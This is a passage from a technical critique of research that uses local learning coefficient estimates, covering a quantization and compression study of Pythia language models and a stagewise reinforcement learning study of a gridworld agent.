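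The paper's theory connects λ with minimum description length, the study of how briefly one can encode data. A sender can transmit n observations by first sending a model and then the data encoded with that model. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code of this kind has a total length exceeding the best possible by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded remainder. They also argue, less formally, that quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of levels, should need about (λ/d) · log₂(1/e) bits per weight, where e is the allowed increase in loss and d is the number of weights.

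In the main experiment, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the loss increase below 0.5. They also damaged the models in ways other than rounding. The table shows how each kind of damage relates to the LLC estimates.

| Damage to the weights | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimise the loss | Levels needed rise linearly over selected checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98 |
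| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Levels needed rise, but the linear fits are worse |
| Replacing matrices with lower-rank versions | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerate less, but the curve flattens late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerate less |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation |
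| Removing attention heads | Results too irregular to compare |

R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so 0.98 is a very close fit. Urdshals and colleagues conclude that the estimates capture meaningful information about model complexity.

But the estimates and the number of levels both rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the levels against training steps gives curves of similar shape. Two quantities that rise smoothly over the same run will often fit a straight line whether or not one affects the other. For example, at ten steps spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2,000 and 90,000, a straight-line fit between the logarithm of the step number and the fourth root of the step number has an R² of 0.98. A harder test would be to compare models at the same stage of training that were trained with different learning rates or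 data.

The theory also does not predict this line, because it relates λ to the logarithm of the number of levels, while the reported fits use the number itself. At the tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. This is at most half a bit, since λ cannot exceed d/2, but the rounding scheme needs at least two bits. The formula holds for very small tolerances and leaves out the constant in the volume law, which contains the curvatures. At a tolerance as large as 0.5, the curvatures may well matter more than λ.

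Curvature alone could make the LLC estimate correlate with the loss increase from rounding. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ adds an error of variance about Δ²/12 to each weight, and for small errors this raises the loss by about Δ² · Tr(H)/24, where Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. The LLC estimate is also proportional to Tr(H) if the chain is very short or the Gaussian pull is very strong. Both would then rise with Tr(H), even if λ stayed the same.

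One result in the table counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A chain under a strong pull spreads every weight by the same amount, so if the estimate only measured Tr(H), it should agree best with the tolerance for noise of the same size in every weight. But its relation to that tolerance is one of the least clear in the study. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training complicated the result.

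### What the Pythia estimates measure

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their estimates. The convergence theory for SGLD has gaps. In principle the inverse temperature should not matter, because the factor nβ in the estimator offsets it, but in practice it changes the result. They also consider it a problem that their estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters.

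The settings largely explain the low estimates. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to add ¼ to the equilibrium estimate. An estimate of 500 could come from 2,000 directions of curvature 10, with any number of flatter directions adding almost nothing.

These estimates are low for λ, but they correspond to very large increases in loss. Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss along the chain, so an estimate of 100 means a rise of 3.3 per token. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token then falls to about one twenty-eighth of its original value. An estimate above 325 would mean that the loss rises by more than 10.8, which is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens. The compression tests allowed a rise of only 0.5, which corresponds to an estimate of 15.

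The chains therefore spend most of their time at parameters where the language model works badly or not at all, whereas the exponent λ describes the limit in which the allowed loss goes to zero. At these settings, the estimate mainly measures how much performance a model loses under a fairly large random disturbance. The close fits suggest that this measure can predict how well a model tolerates rounding, but it need not be close to λ or rise and fall with it.

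The estimates are sound as comparisons only within one model. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻³ and 200 steps for the smallest model, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 100 steps for the largest. The product of step size and number of steps is almost 700 times smaller for the largest model, although their adaptive sampler changes the actual step for each weight. A difference between the estimates for Pythia-14M and Pythia-6.9B may therefore be due to the settings.

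### Stages of a reinforcement learning agent

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses estimates of the local learning coefficient, λ, to test a prediction about the order in which an agent learns simple and complex policies. The theory extends Watanabe's free energy formula from losses to regret. With little data, the formula favours simple policies even if their regret is high, and with more data it favours complex policies with lower regret. The study predicts by analogy that an agent trained with SGD will pass through stages in which regret falls and λ rises.

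The agent moves through a grid to find a piece of cheese. In about a third of the episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and otherwise it can be anywhere. The agent's policy went through three phases:

1. It moved up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left region along a fixed route, passing through the cheese's location where possible.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

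At each transition, regret fell and the LLC estimate rose, both sharply, a pattern called "opposing staircases" in the study. The sampler settings suit a comparison better than those for ResNet18 because the chains have time to get fairly close to equilibrium. The order of the policies also makes sense, since going straight to the cheese requires more information than always moving up and left.

Part of the rise may come from the estimator, which subtracts the regret at the checkpoint from the average regret along the chain and multiplies the difference by nβ. Average regret lies between zero and the regret of the worst possible policy, so the estimate is bounded too. When the regret at the checkpoint falls, both bounds rise by nβ times the fall. With nβ at 1,000, a drop of 0.05 raises them by 50.

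This matters most in the early phases. An agent with high regret is probably not at a minimum, so the chain can find better policies nearby, and each 0.01 reduction in average regret lowers the estimate by 10. Once the agent is nearly optimal, the chain can find little improvement, so the estimate would rise between phases even if the number of curved directions stayed the same. If the chain instead drifts to a generic policy with roughly the same regret whatever the checkpoint, the estimate is roughly a constant minus nβ times the checkpoint's regret, and the two staircases mirror each other. Plotting the chain's average regret separately from the checkpoint's would reveal this drift, because the chain's average would stay almost level while the checkpoint's regret fell.
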